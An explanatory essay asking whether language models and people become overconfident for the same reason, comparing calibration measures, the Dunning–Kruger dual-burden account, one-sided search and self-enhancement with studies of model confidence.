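# Do AI models and people become overconfident for the same reason?

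## What overconfidence is, and three explanations for it in AI models

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Someone who feels 80% sure of each answer on a quiz and gets 60% right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Psychologists have documented this error in people since at least the 1970s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, show it too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their chosen answers and got 79% right.

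In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that six language models overestimated themselves most in the programming languages they handled worst. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported a similar pattern in people in 1999. Singh and colleagues listed three possible explanations: the effect has the same cognitive mechanism in people and models, it is cognitive in both but the mechanisms differ, or it is "purely statistical".

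The shared-mechanism explanation is that the same kind of processing produces overconfidence in people and in AI models. The different-mechanism explanation is that overconfidence has real causes in both, but the causes differ. The statistical explanation is that noise, bounded scales (nobody can score below zero or be more than 100% sure) and the way researchers calculate the gap between confidence and performance produce the pattern without any special failure of self-assessment.

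According to the shared-mechanism explanation, people and language models become overconfident because the step that turns evidence about an answer into a judgment of confidence goes wrong in the same way in both. This could be true even if brains and language models are built differently.

Singh and colleagues left the choice open, but not quite consistently. In the same discussion, they wrote that the mechanisms behind AI behavior "remain fundamentally distinct" from human ones, which would rule out a shared mechanism, and they offered no test of that claim. They also suggested that learning a skill includes learning to judge how well one has performed it, which might explain overconfidence in both people and models. They proposed testing this by training models in different ways and checking whether performance and self-assessment always improve together. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans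 Versus Artificial Intelligence*, an Association for Psychological Science (APS) column for psychology teachers, says that people and models both give confidence ratings that exceed their accuracy, "though not necessarily for the same reasons".

### Calibration, and three kinds of overconfidence

In this research, confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to an answer being right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives answers with 80% confidence, the forecaster gets 80% of those answers right.

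Computer scientists usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

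ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE. Michael and colleagues therefore also computed overconfidence, as average confidence minus average accuracy over all the questions.

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes using the example of a ten-question quiz. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five questions right when you got three. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking you did better than others, such as believing you came top of the class when half the class beat you. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. For example, when researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain figures such as the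 length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

These errors don't always occur together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy surveyed examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement.

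Most studies of overestimation measure confidence one question at a time, which cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. In one classic item, people choose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Suppose someone picks "liqueur" with 95% confidence, but answers of this kind are right 70% of the time. The 25-percentage-point gap is overprecision, because the person is too certain of a fact about absinthe. It is also overestimation, because the person expects 0.95 points from a one-question test that yields 0.70 on average.

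To separate the two, researchers need a situation in which someone can be too sure of having done *badly*. A single two-option question doesn't provide one, because being too sure that "precious stone" was the wrong choice is the same as being too sure that "liqueur" is the answer. Researchers can instead ask people to estimate their total score on a whole test and say how certain they are of that estimate. A student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed has underestimated her score and is too sure of her estimate. Michael and colleagues, who asked their 11 models about single items, acknowledged the confound and recommended using whole-test estimates in later work on models.

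### Level, slope and discrimination

There is a second ambiguity, and it matters more for deciding between the explanations. Even with one kind of question and one kind of confidence, "how overconfident?" has more than one answer. Take a made-up respondent, human or machine, on ten questions:

| Question | Difficulty | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | 90% | right |
| 2 | easy | 90% | right |
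| 3 | easy | 80% | right |
| 4 | easy | 80% | right |
| 5 | easy | 60% | right |
| 6 | hard | 90% | wrong |
| 7 | hard | 80% | right |
| 8 | hard | 70% | wrong |
| 9 | hard | 60% | right |
| 10 | hard | 50% | wrong |

The *level* of overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. With average confidence of 75% and accuracy of 70%, the respondent is overconfident by 5 points.

The *slope* is how the gap changes with difficulty or skill. On the easy questions, confidence averages 80% and accuracy is 100%, a gap of −20 points. On the hard ones, confidence averages 70% and accuracy is 40%, a gap of +30. The gap rises by 50 points from easy to hard.

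*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 2, and each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 13/21, or about 0.62.

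Another respondent gets the same questions right but reports 70% confidence every time. The level is zero, and so is the ECE, because all ten answers fall into one bin with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy. But the slope is worse, at 60 points, and discrimination falls to 0.5. The original respondent is more informative, even though their ECE is 33 points when each confidence value has its own bin.

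Real models' recalibrated confidence can be accurate on average but do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family and compared their stated confidence with a measure of how often repeated answers agreed. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after recalibration (0.037 against 0.070) but only half the resolution, meaning that accuracy varied much less between its high and low values. The models got about 28% of these questions right, and the recalibrated values were mostly close to that figure. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated in the same way.

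Psychologists call discrimination *metacognitive sensitivity*, where metacognition means judging one's own thinking. Sensitivity depends partly on how good the respondent is at the task, so researchers also calculate *metacognitive efficiency*. They express how well confidence tracks correctness on the same scale as task performance (meta-d′), then divide it by task performance (d′). A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. The choice of measure can affect how models compare. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison in which AUROC and efficiency ranked the models in exactly opposite orders.

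A cause can change one of these quantities without changing the others. If training makes a model add ten points to every confidence it states, the level rises by ten, but slope and discrimination stay the same (as long as nothing hits the 100% ceiling). If confidence instead responds too weakly to difficulty, the slope is steep and the level depends on which questions are asked. In the table, confidence falls 10 points where accuracy falls 60, so with only the hard half of the quiz, the same respondent would be overconfident by 30 points instead of 5. The statistical explanation could therefore be right about the slope and still not account for a positive level. Similar slopes in people and models also wouldn't show why either discriminates well or badly.

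In the Dunning–Kruger pattern, the lowest performers overestimate themselves most, while the best performers overestimate themselves only a little or even underestimate themselves. The term refers to this pattern in the data, whatever causes it.

The hard–easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977, and Michael and colleagues found it in models by asking them to guess the age at which a person would die. When the guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models reported 34% confidence but had about a 10% chance of being right. When it could be off by up to 20 years, they reported 81% confidence and had a 92% chance of being right.

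The Dunning–Kruger pattern is a difference between performers and the hard–easy effect is a difference between tasks, but the distinction is less clear in research on AI. Singh and colleagues looked for the Dunning–Kruger pattern both between models and within a single model across programming languages. A language in which a model does badly is a hard task for that model, so the within-model pattern is difficult to tell from a hard–easy effect.

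### How a language model gets its confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust it so that, given the text so far, it assigns high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a *base model*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as having learned the distribution of language in its training text.

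In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good responses and with rewards, many of them based on people's ratings of competing answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Most people have only used these *instruction-tuned* models. Text prediction favors probabilities that match how often words actually follow one another, while post-training favors answers that raters and tests score highly.

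Neither stage gives a model a single confidence score, so researchers have to choose how to measure confidence. Four methods are common.

*Token probability* comes directly from the model's output. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model assigns to an option's letter, such as B. For a longer answer, researchers combine the probabilities of all its tokens, often with a geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. The weakness of this measure is that it captures confidence in a wording, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" have different probabilities even when they are the same answer.

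Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided that problem with a method called *P(True)*. The model first proposes an answer. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to "True". In tests on base models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them.

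*Stated confidence* is what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Researchers can measure it without access to the model's internals, and it is the closest match to what psychologists ask of people. However, the answers are coarse. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

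A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of estimating confidence on eight open models. They found trained probes the most reliable, but probes require access to the model's weights and a supply of labeled examples. A probe can also succeed by picking up on the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. In 9 of 11 cases involving factual recall, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Even a good probe shows only that an outside classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

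### When the readings disagree

Steyvers and Peters report that token-based measures generally distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence does. The efficiency ratios that Liu and colleagues collected are consistent with this. They range from roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities and from 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence, although they come from separate studies of different models.

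A more controlled comparison complicates this picture. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They held every answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read its token probability. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

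This changed more than the scale. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so where the researchers took the reading determined which measure discriminated better on average.

Stated confidence can vary with the format used to ask for it. Ghosh and colleagues used three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. No two formats correlated above 0.25. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the option. A respondent who really was 90% sure would expect to gain 0.7 points by answering and nothing by passing.

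Work on the models' internals suggests that stated confidence and token probability differ by more than noise. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers used the activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B model just before it answered to predict both its stated confidence and its (recalibrated) token-based confidence. Each prediction went well beyond what the other measure could account for. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the internal direction that tracks accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one behind stated confidence, so a model's activity can shift a long way along one with hardly any change along the other.

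A claim that a model is overconfident therefore has to specify how confidence was measured, and sometimes even the prompt. Stated confidence is the natural measure for comparing models with people, because people have no token probabilities. If a study compares a model's token probabilities with the percentages people state, any difference or similarity it finds may come from using two different measures.

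## The case for a shared mechanism

The claim that people and language models become overconfident through the same mechanism could mean that they face the same problem, solve it through the same steps, or use the same physical parts. Brains are made of living cells and language models run on computer chips, so only the first two are possible.

People and AI models share a mechanism for overconfidence only if they become overconfident through the same steps. For example, both might settle on an answer, look mainly for reasons that support it, and base their confidence on how much support they find. Showing that they face the same problem is not enough. Without an answer key, a student and a language model both have to judge an answer with much the same knowledge that produced it. But a grandmaster and a chess program also face the same problem, and the program searches millions of positions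 while the grandmaster considers a few. If both make the same blunder, it may only be because the position is hard.

Two very different systems can develop the same steps independently, which is called *convergence*. Birds and bats, for example, evolved wings separately. An AI model that has to answer questions from limited evidence might develop the same shortcuts as people because those shortcuts usually work.

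Language models may instead *inherit* overconfidence from the human-written text they learn from, because people often sound surer than they should. A model that has learned to write "definitely" or "I'm 90% sure" wherever people tend to write it will sound overconfident too. Human and machine overconfidence would then have a shared origin but not a shared mechanism, because the model wouldn't need to weigh any evidence about its own answer. Models could also learn the reasoning that leads people to overconfidence, since people often write out their reasoning. That would be a shared mechanism, but showing it would take evidence about how the model reaches its confidence, not just similar wording.

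### The dual-burden account

The best-known candidate for the shared steps comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which tested Cornell undergraduates on humor, logic and grammar. In the humor test, students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The logic and grammar tests had 20 questions each, and a further study used ten logic puzzles with cards. Students then estimated their ability as a percentile among their peers and, except in the humor test, how many questions they had answered correctly.

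| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: self-rated ability | Bottom quarter: actual → estimated score | Top quarter: actual → estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 68th | 9.6 → 14.2 of 20 | 16.9 → 14.0 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 9.2 → 12.9 of 20 | 16.4 → 16.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th | 0.3 → 5.5 of 10 | 10 → just under 9 |

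The bottom quarter overestimated both their percentiles and their raw scores. The percentile result is more famous, but it measures overplacement, which is a mistake about other people as well as oneself. The raw scores are therefore the better comparison for language models.

Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by a "dual burden":

1. In a field such as grammar, getting an answer right takes knowledge of the rules.
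2. Checking whether an answer is right takes knowledge of the same rules.
3. People who don't know the rules therefore make more mistakes and are also worse at noticing them.
4. People usually give the answer that seems best to them, so unless they notice a mistake, they assume they were right.
5. The weakest performers end up counting the largest number of wrong answers as right.

One of the card puzzles shows how this works. Four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. Someone who thinks that testing a rule means looking for cases that fit it might choose A and 7. When they check their answer, they apply the same mistaken idea and find nothing wrong.

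Kruger and Dunning limited their account to fields, such as grammar, in which knowing what is right is most of what it takes to do it. Golf is not such a field, and a bad golfer can also see the ball land in the trees. They also thought that people need some minimal knowledge before they can overestimate themselves. Most people, for example, know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. Much of what people ask language models to do is more like grammar than golf, though a model that can run its own code and gets an error when the code fails has feedback similar to the golfer's.

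### Why the pattern alone doesn't prove it

Suppose that someone with skill *s* answers a share *s* of ten questions correctly and, looking back, notices the same share *s* of their own errors. They never mistake a right answer for a wrong one. The number they believe they got right is

10 − *s* × 10(1 − *s*)

Of ten questions, a person with *s* = 0.2 gets two right and eight wrong, notices 1.6 of the errors on average, and believes they scored 8.4. A person with *s* = 0.8 gets eight right, notices 1.6 of their two errors, and also believes they scored 8.4. The weaker person therefore overestimates their score by 6.4 questions and the stronger one by 0.4. The results of the 20-question logic test were similar, with estimates of 14.2 in the bottom quarter and 14.0 in the top quarter.

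If there were no dual burden and everyone noticed half of their errors, whatever their skill, the weaker person would believe they got 6 questions right and the stronger person 9. The weaker person would still overestimate more, by 4 questions compared with 1, because they have more errors to miss. This is closer to the grammar test, where estimates rose with skill. So the Dunning–Kruger pattern can appear even when everyone is equally good at spotting mistakes.

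(Neither version produces underestimation. The top quarter on the 20-question logic test underestimated their scores by almost three points, but there were only 13 of them and the result fell just short of statistical significance.)

The dual-burden account depends on weaker performers missing a larger *share* of errors. Some evidence that they do comes from a follow-up to the grammar test, in which Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quarters back a few weeks later to grade five other students' tests. The top quarter's grades correlated 0.66 with the real scores, and the bottom quarter's only 0.37. The bottom quarter also didn't lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better tests than their own. This is good evidence for the account, because vanity can't easily explain why someone misjudges a stranger's grammar.

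The training experiment is even stronger evidence. After the 140 students had finished the card puzzles and estimated their scores, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of them a ten-minute lesson in solving such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong and estimated their scores again. In the bottom quarter, the 19 students who got the lesson lowered their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while the 18 who didn't get it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The answers hadn't changed, so the improvement came from what the students had learned. If their overconfidence were purely a statistical artifact, a lesson given after the test shouldn't have reduced it.

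Kruger and Dunning also argued that the lesson worked by improving metacognition. After the lesson, students in the bottom quarter correctly judged whether 9.3 of their ten answers were right or wrong, compared with 3.5 without it. But these students had solved almost none of the puzzles. For someone with ten wrong answers, the number judged correctly is ten minus the number they think they got right, so this is nearly the same measurement as the estimated score. The lesson also came close to giving students an answer key. The experiment shows that learning a skill can be enough to reveal old mistakes, but it doesn't show how much everyday overestimation comes from lacking the skill.

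Larger studies have since tested the idea. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) describes work by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), who gave logic or grammar quizzes to more than 3,500 people in each of two studies. They compared several mathematical models of how people estimate their scores, and the best one assumed that weaker performers are worse at judging whether each answer is right.

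In Jansen and colleagues' Bayesian model, people combine what they already expected with evidence from the task. Someone can do this rationally and still be overconfident. In a made-up example, two people each expect to get 70% of the questions right, and each feels that a particular answer is wrong. The first person's feelings about whether an answer is right are accurate 90% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike, while the second person's are accurate only 60% of the time. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the first person's confidence in the answer drops from 70% to 21%, but the second person's drops only to 61%.

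This version of the dual burden probably transfers most easily to AI. It requires only a starting estimate that is too high and a signal of error that gets weaker as skill falls, without any pride or self-deception.

Dunning also says that people are more overconfident when they have a systematic misconception than when they simply don't know. For example, £100 invested at 5% compound interest grows to £265 in 20 years. Some people think the money grows in a straight line, so they answer £200 and are quite confident. Others have no theory and are more aware that they don't know the answer.

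### One-sided search and missing knowledge

Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that their account couldn't explain why the other three quarters of their students also overrated themselves, by an average of just over six percentile points. Other research suggests a more general cause: people base their confidence too much on whatever evidence comes to mind in favor of an answer.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the psychologists who had described the hard–easy effect, tested this with Asher Koriat in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). They asked people two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered some questions in the usual way and others after writing down every reason they could find for and against each option. Listing the reasons made their confidence considerably more accurate. The remaining overconfidence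 was mostly in answers they were at least 90% confident in.

In the second experiment, two hundred people chose an answer and then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. Only those who wrote a contradicting reason became significantly better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, and Koriat and colleagues inferred that people were already thinking of supporting reasons unprompted. Contradicting reasons were also hard to come up with. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for them because they wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

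The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit the same explanation. Confidence correlated 0.56 with the total strength of people's reasons for the answer they chose, but about zero with the strength of their reasons against it or for the other option. On that account, writing one reason of each kind should have helped about as much as writing a contradicting reason alone, but its effect was small and not significant. Koriat and colleagues noticed that in this group the contradicting reasons were often just qualifications of the supporting ones.

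Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) later argued in *Known Unknowns* that people also focus on the evidence they have and neglect the evidence they lack. In their second study, students answering four-option questions were overconfident by 23.5 percentage points. Overconfidence was 17.2 points in a group who first wrote down two reasons for options they had rejected, and 15.5 points in a group who first wrote down two pieces of missing information.

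Thinking about alternatives raised accuracy from 38% to 44% but did not change confidence, while thinking about missing information lowered confidence from 61% to 57% without significantly changing accuracy. In a third study, with 250 people and randomly selected questions, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, but thinking about the alternative had no significant effect. The evidence that one-sided search explains overconfidence is therefore weaker than Koriat and colleagues' results alone suggest.

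Listing unknowns didn't simply make everyone more cautious. On topics where people were normally overconfident, it cut the gap from 15.3 points to 6.8. On topics where they weren't, it changed little. (The difference between these two effects just missed statistical significance, so this needs more evidence.)

Walters and colleagues also distinguished between gaps that people can notice when prompted and gaps that they can't. An intelligence analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may forget to ask whether it has enriched uranium, but will notice the gap when told to think about what is missing. Someone who doesn't know that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium won't notice it even when prompted. The second case is the dual burden again, since the person lacks the knowledge that would reveal the gap. The two ideas can therefore both contribute to overconfidence, with everyone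 neglecting missing evidence and lack of skill making that neglect harder to correct.

Don Moore, who with Paul Healy separated overprecision from the other kinds of overconfidence, has proposed the most general theory of this kind. In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2022), he argues that people are too certain because they neglect some of the ways they could be wrong, and that considering them all is difficult when there are many.

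Overlooking ways that an answer could be wrong would produce overconfidence, and more of it on harder questions. Suppose an answer can go wrong in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance. It then has a 60% chance of being right, but someone who thinks of only three of the ways will be 86% confident. If a harder question has 20 such ways and the person still thinks of only three, their confidence stays at 86% while the chance of being right falls to 36%.

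The calculation works for any system with a limited search, including a language model. Because the theory is so general, it is weaker evidence that people and models become overconfident through the same steps. Both could overlook ways of being wrong, but they might overlook different ones or do so for different reasons.

### Models that stop searching early

The closest match to these ideas in research on AI is a study of problems with many correct answers. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked language models to find every valid course timetable under a set of constraints, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. The models then stated how confident they were in their set of solutions, and the researchers compared that confidence with the share of the correct solutions the models had found.

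They tested three pairs of models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. One model in each pair reasoned briefly before answering, and the other was built to reason at length and revise its work. The brief reasoners found few solutions but were very confident that they had found them all. Their expected calibration error was above 78 percentage points in every family. Extended reasoning reduced the error by at least 18 points. The error fell to single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 56 points for the open models. As the problems got harder, the brief reasoners found a smaller share of the solutions but remained highly confident, whereas the extended reasoners became less confident.

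Guan and colleagues attribute this to "cognitive rigidity", meaning that a model settles too early on a narrow set of reasoning paths. When they prompted the models to reconsider, the brief reasoners found new solutions at rates below 0.3%, compared with 0.5% to 3% for extended reasoners. However, DeepSeek's brief reasoner corrected at least 95% of its earlier wrong solutions, so it could fix existing solutions even though it rarely found new ones.

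To look for an internal cause, Guan and colleagues measured *attention entropy* in one model, Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode on and off. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier words as it produces the next one, and entropy is higher when attention spreads across more of those words. In the middle layers, roughly 15 to 30, entropy was higher with extended reasoning on, which also made the model less overconfident. Near the last layer, entropy was lower with it on. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model explores broadly and then decides firmly when extended reasoning is on, but narrows early and ends up uncertain when it is off.

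This is weak evidence for a claim about mechanism. A model could attend to many words in the problem while considering only one solution. The researchers also didn't change the entropy to see whether overconfidence would change with it. A simpler experiment is more convincing. When they added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer from a model that reasons briefly, the model found more correct solutions, so it had stopped before finding all the ones it could. But its overconfidence fell only slightly.

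The resemblance to people is partial too. Koriat and colleagues' participants neglected reasons why their answer might be wrong, whereas Guan and colleagues' models neglected other correct answers, and a second valid timetable isn't evidence against the first. In both cases, the search stops soon after it produces something acceptable, and confidence doesn't reflect what a longer search would have found.

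### Confidence in one's best answer

In a July 2026 Nautilus interview, *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do*, Dunning said that chatbots show the Dunning–Kruger effect because, with some exceptions, they don't know when to hold back. His example was a game in which people make up a phrase and ask a chatbot what it means, and the chatbot explains it instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

For a talk in October 2025, Dunning asked the University of Michigan's chatbot what people mean by "eating a taco upside down", a phrase he had just invented. It offered several meanings. The text of the talk appears in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning and Patton, 2026). Similarly, in one of his studies, 83% of students who had taken a course in psychology and law claimed some knowledge of legal concepts that the researchers had made up. Dunning argued that brains, like AI systems, supply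 confident answers even when they shouldn't, and that this comes from how people think and doesn't depend on ego.

If he is right about ego, that removes one obstacle to a shared mechanism. But a chatbot explaining a made-up phrase is weak evidence for the dual burden in particular, because training that rewards answering could also make a chatbot answer when it should decline.

In the interview, Dunning also gave a simple explanation of the hard–easy effect. People's confidence is always moderate to high, he said, because they have already come to the best answer they can. That answer is usually wrong on hard tasks and right on easy ones. Someone who is about 70% confident in every answer will be overconfident by about 30 points when 40% of their answers are right, and underconfident by about 25 points when 95% are.

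One example in his talk fits this well. When Americans are asked in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun, they are about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% correctly choose winter, fewer than if they had guessed at random among the four seasons. Most people choose summer, which seems to follow from something they know about heat, so they have no reason to feel that they are guessing.

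If producing an answer raises confidence in it, confidence should be lower when no answer is given. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which language models gave confidence scores for sets of questions without answering them. Overconfidence fell significantly, especially on difficult tasks. Dunning's explanation predicts this, but the models were also rating sets of questions instead of single ones, which might have helped for other reasons.

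In the same experiments, larger models showed the hard–easy effect, as people do. But smaller models were overconfident at every level of difficulty, and the models' self-assessments generally varied less with difficulty than people's did. A shared mechanism would have to explain why only larger models show the human pattern, and why they show it more weakly than people do.

Dunning has also reported that human experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but are even more confident than novices when they are wrong. Skill therefore doesn't improve every part of self-assessment, contrary to what the simplest version of the dual burden might suggest.

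### Which human causes could apply to a model?

Singh and colleagues, in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, doubted that most explanations of the human effect could carry over to AI. They said three don't apply directly: people's overly positive beliefs about themselves, the distribution of strong and weak performers in the human population, and a lack of incentive to assess oneself accurately. They made an exception for the metacognitive explanation, which links learning a skill to learning to judge it.

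The point about incentives only slightly weakens the shared-mechanism explanation. Dunning, Kruger and colleagues promised people up to $100 for accurate self-assessments, and the overconfidence remained. If a lack of incentive isn't the main cause of overconfidence in people, it doesn't matter much whether it could be a cause in models.

Positive beliefs about oneself are a bigger problem. In his October 2025 talk, Dunning said that people base much of their self-evaluation on existing views of their abilities, not on their experience of the task. He described a science quiz on which male and female students did equally well, but the men were 20 percent more likely to volunteer for a science quiz show afterward because they thought they had done better. The dual-burden account needs something like this because people who fail to notice an error are left with their prior assumptions about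 themselves, and they overestimate only if those assumptions were favorable.

A language model may have no self-image, but it can still have a default estimate, such as a tendency to write "90%" when nothing suggests a lower number. In a model like Jansen and colleagues', the source of the starting estimate doesn't matter. But if people get theirs from a flattering self-image and language models get theirs from human text or post-training, only part of the mechanism is shared. The difficulty of detecting errors might explain the slope in both, while the level would have different causes.

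Singh and colleagues left their proposed test of the metacognitive explanation to later work, but they ran a similar experiment. They trained models on one programming language or on eight and found what they described as a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect in the specialized models, especially those trained on only one. But they measured overestimation here as the difference between two kinds of confidence, one from direct ratings and one from asking which of two questions the model was surer about, rather than the difference between confidence and accuracy. The result therefore can't show whether the models' skill and self-assessment improved together.

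### What a shared mechanism predicts

If the dual burden applies to language models, weaker models should fail to notice a larger share of their errors, not just a larger number. Their confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones less well, so the prediction concerns discrimination as well as slope.

If models and people become overconfident for the same reason, training should affect models as it affected Kruger and Dunning's students. Suppose a model answers questions about a programming language it handles badly. Researchers then teach it the language, without training it to judge its confidence, and ask how confident it is in its old answers. Its confidence should drop for the wrong answers and stay about the same for the right ones. If it drops equally for both, the model has only become more cautious.

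If one-sided search makes models overconfident, asking a model for a reason in favor of its answer should barely change its confidence, while asking for a reason against it should reduce overconfidence. Asking what information is missing should help mainly when the model knows enough about the topic to identify the gaps. Models should also be more overconfident on topics where training has given them a consistent misconception than on topics where it has taught them almost nothing.

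If a model has only inherited a confident way of writing from human text, its stated confidence should follow how confidently people write about a topic, even when the model is much more or less accurate than they are. If the cause is convergence, overconfidence should also appear in models that have never learned from human expressions of certainty, as long as they have to judge their answers with the same limited knowledge that produced them.

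## The case for different mechanisms

Overconfidence can protect people's self-esteem and help them impress others. A language model has no career or friendships that could benefit from overconfidence, so supporters of the different-mechanism explanation look for the cause in its training. Singh and colleagues took this view in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, attributing overconfidence in AI to technical factors such as training data and architecture rather than to self-awareness or intent.

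### What people gain from overconfidence

Psychologists call the wish to see oneself favorably *self-enhancement*. According to Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), people value the skills they have, care less about those they lack, and often compare themselves with others who make them feel better off. The same motive can affect what people think success requires. A sociable person might decide that good leaders are sociable, and so expect to be a good leader.

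Much of the debate over motives is about the *better-than-average effect*, people's tendency to rate themselves above most others on good qualities. In a 2012 study by Jonathon Brown, described in a Macmillan psychology textbook, undergraduates rated how well certain traits described themselves and most other people. On average, they gave themselves 4.25 and most other people 3.1. Brown argued that people rate themselves higher because they want to feel good about themselves, while other psychologists had explained the gap without any motive.

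The gap alone doesn't settle the matter, because people also know more about themselves than about others and may simply think harder about their own good qualities. Better evidence for a motive is that people flatter themselves most on the traits they care about, as Tam, Leung and colleagues, in *The better-than-average effect in Hong Kong and the United States*, point out. (People may also think more about those traits, so this isn't decisive either.)

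People sometimes rate themselves below average, believing, for example, that they are less likely than others to live past 100. Moore and Small (2007) argue that motivational accounts generally don't explain such cases well, since a wish to feel superior should make people rate themselves above average. Dunning and Kruger found that cash rewards did not correct overconfidence, which is also hard to explain if people are only flattering themselves.

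Overconfidence may also benefit people through its effect on others. Anderson, Brion and colleagues tested this in six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012). In one, MBA students marked the names, events and book titles they recognized on a list that included some the researchers had made up. Students who claimed to recognize more of the invented items ended up with higher status in their project teams.

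A further study suggested that overconfidence brought people status because they behaved in ways that made them look competent. The last two studies measured people's desire for status or experimentally increased it, and found that wanting status made people more overconfident. This finding matters to the argument because overconfidence could bring status even if people weren't overconfident in order to get it.

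In these studies, other people had little chance of discovering how good someone really was. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, therefore let groups learn their members' actual ability. Group members still viewed the overconfident people positively, so revealing the overconfidence didn't cancel its benefit.

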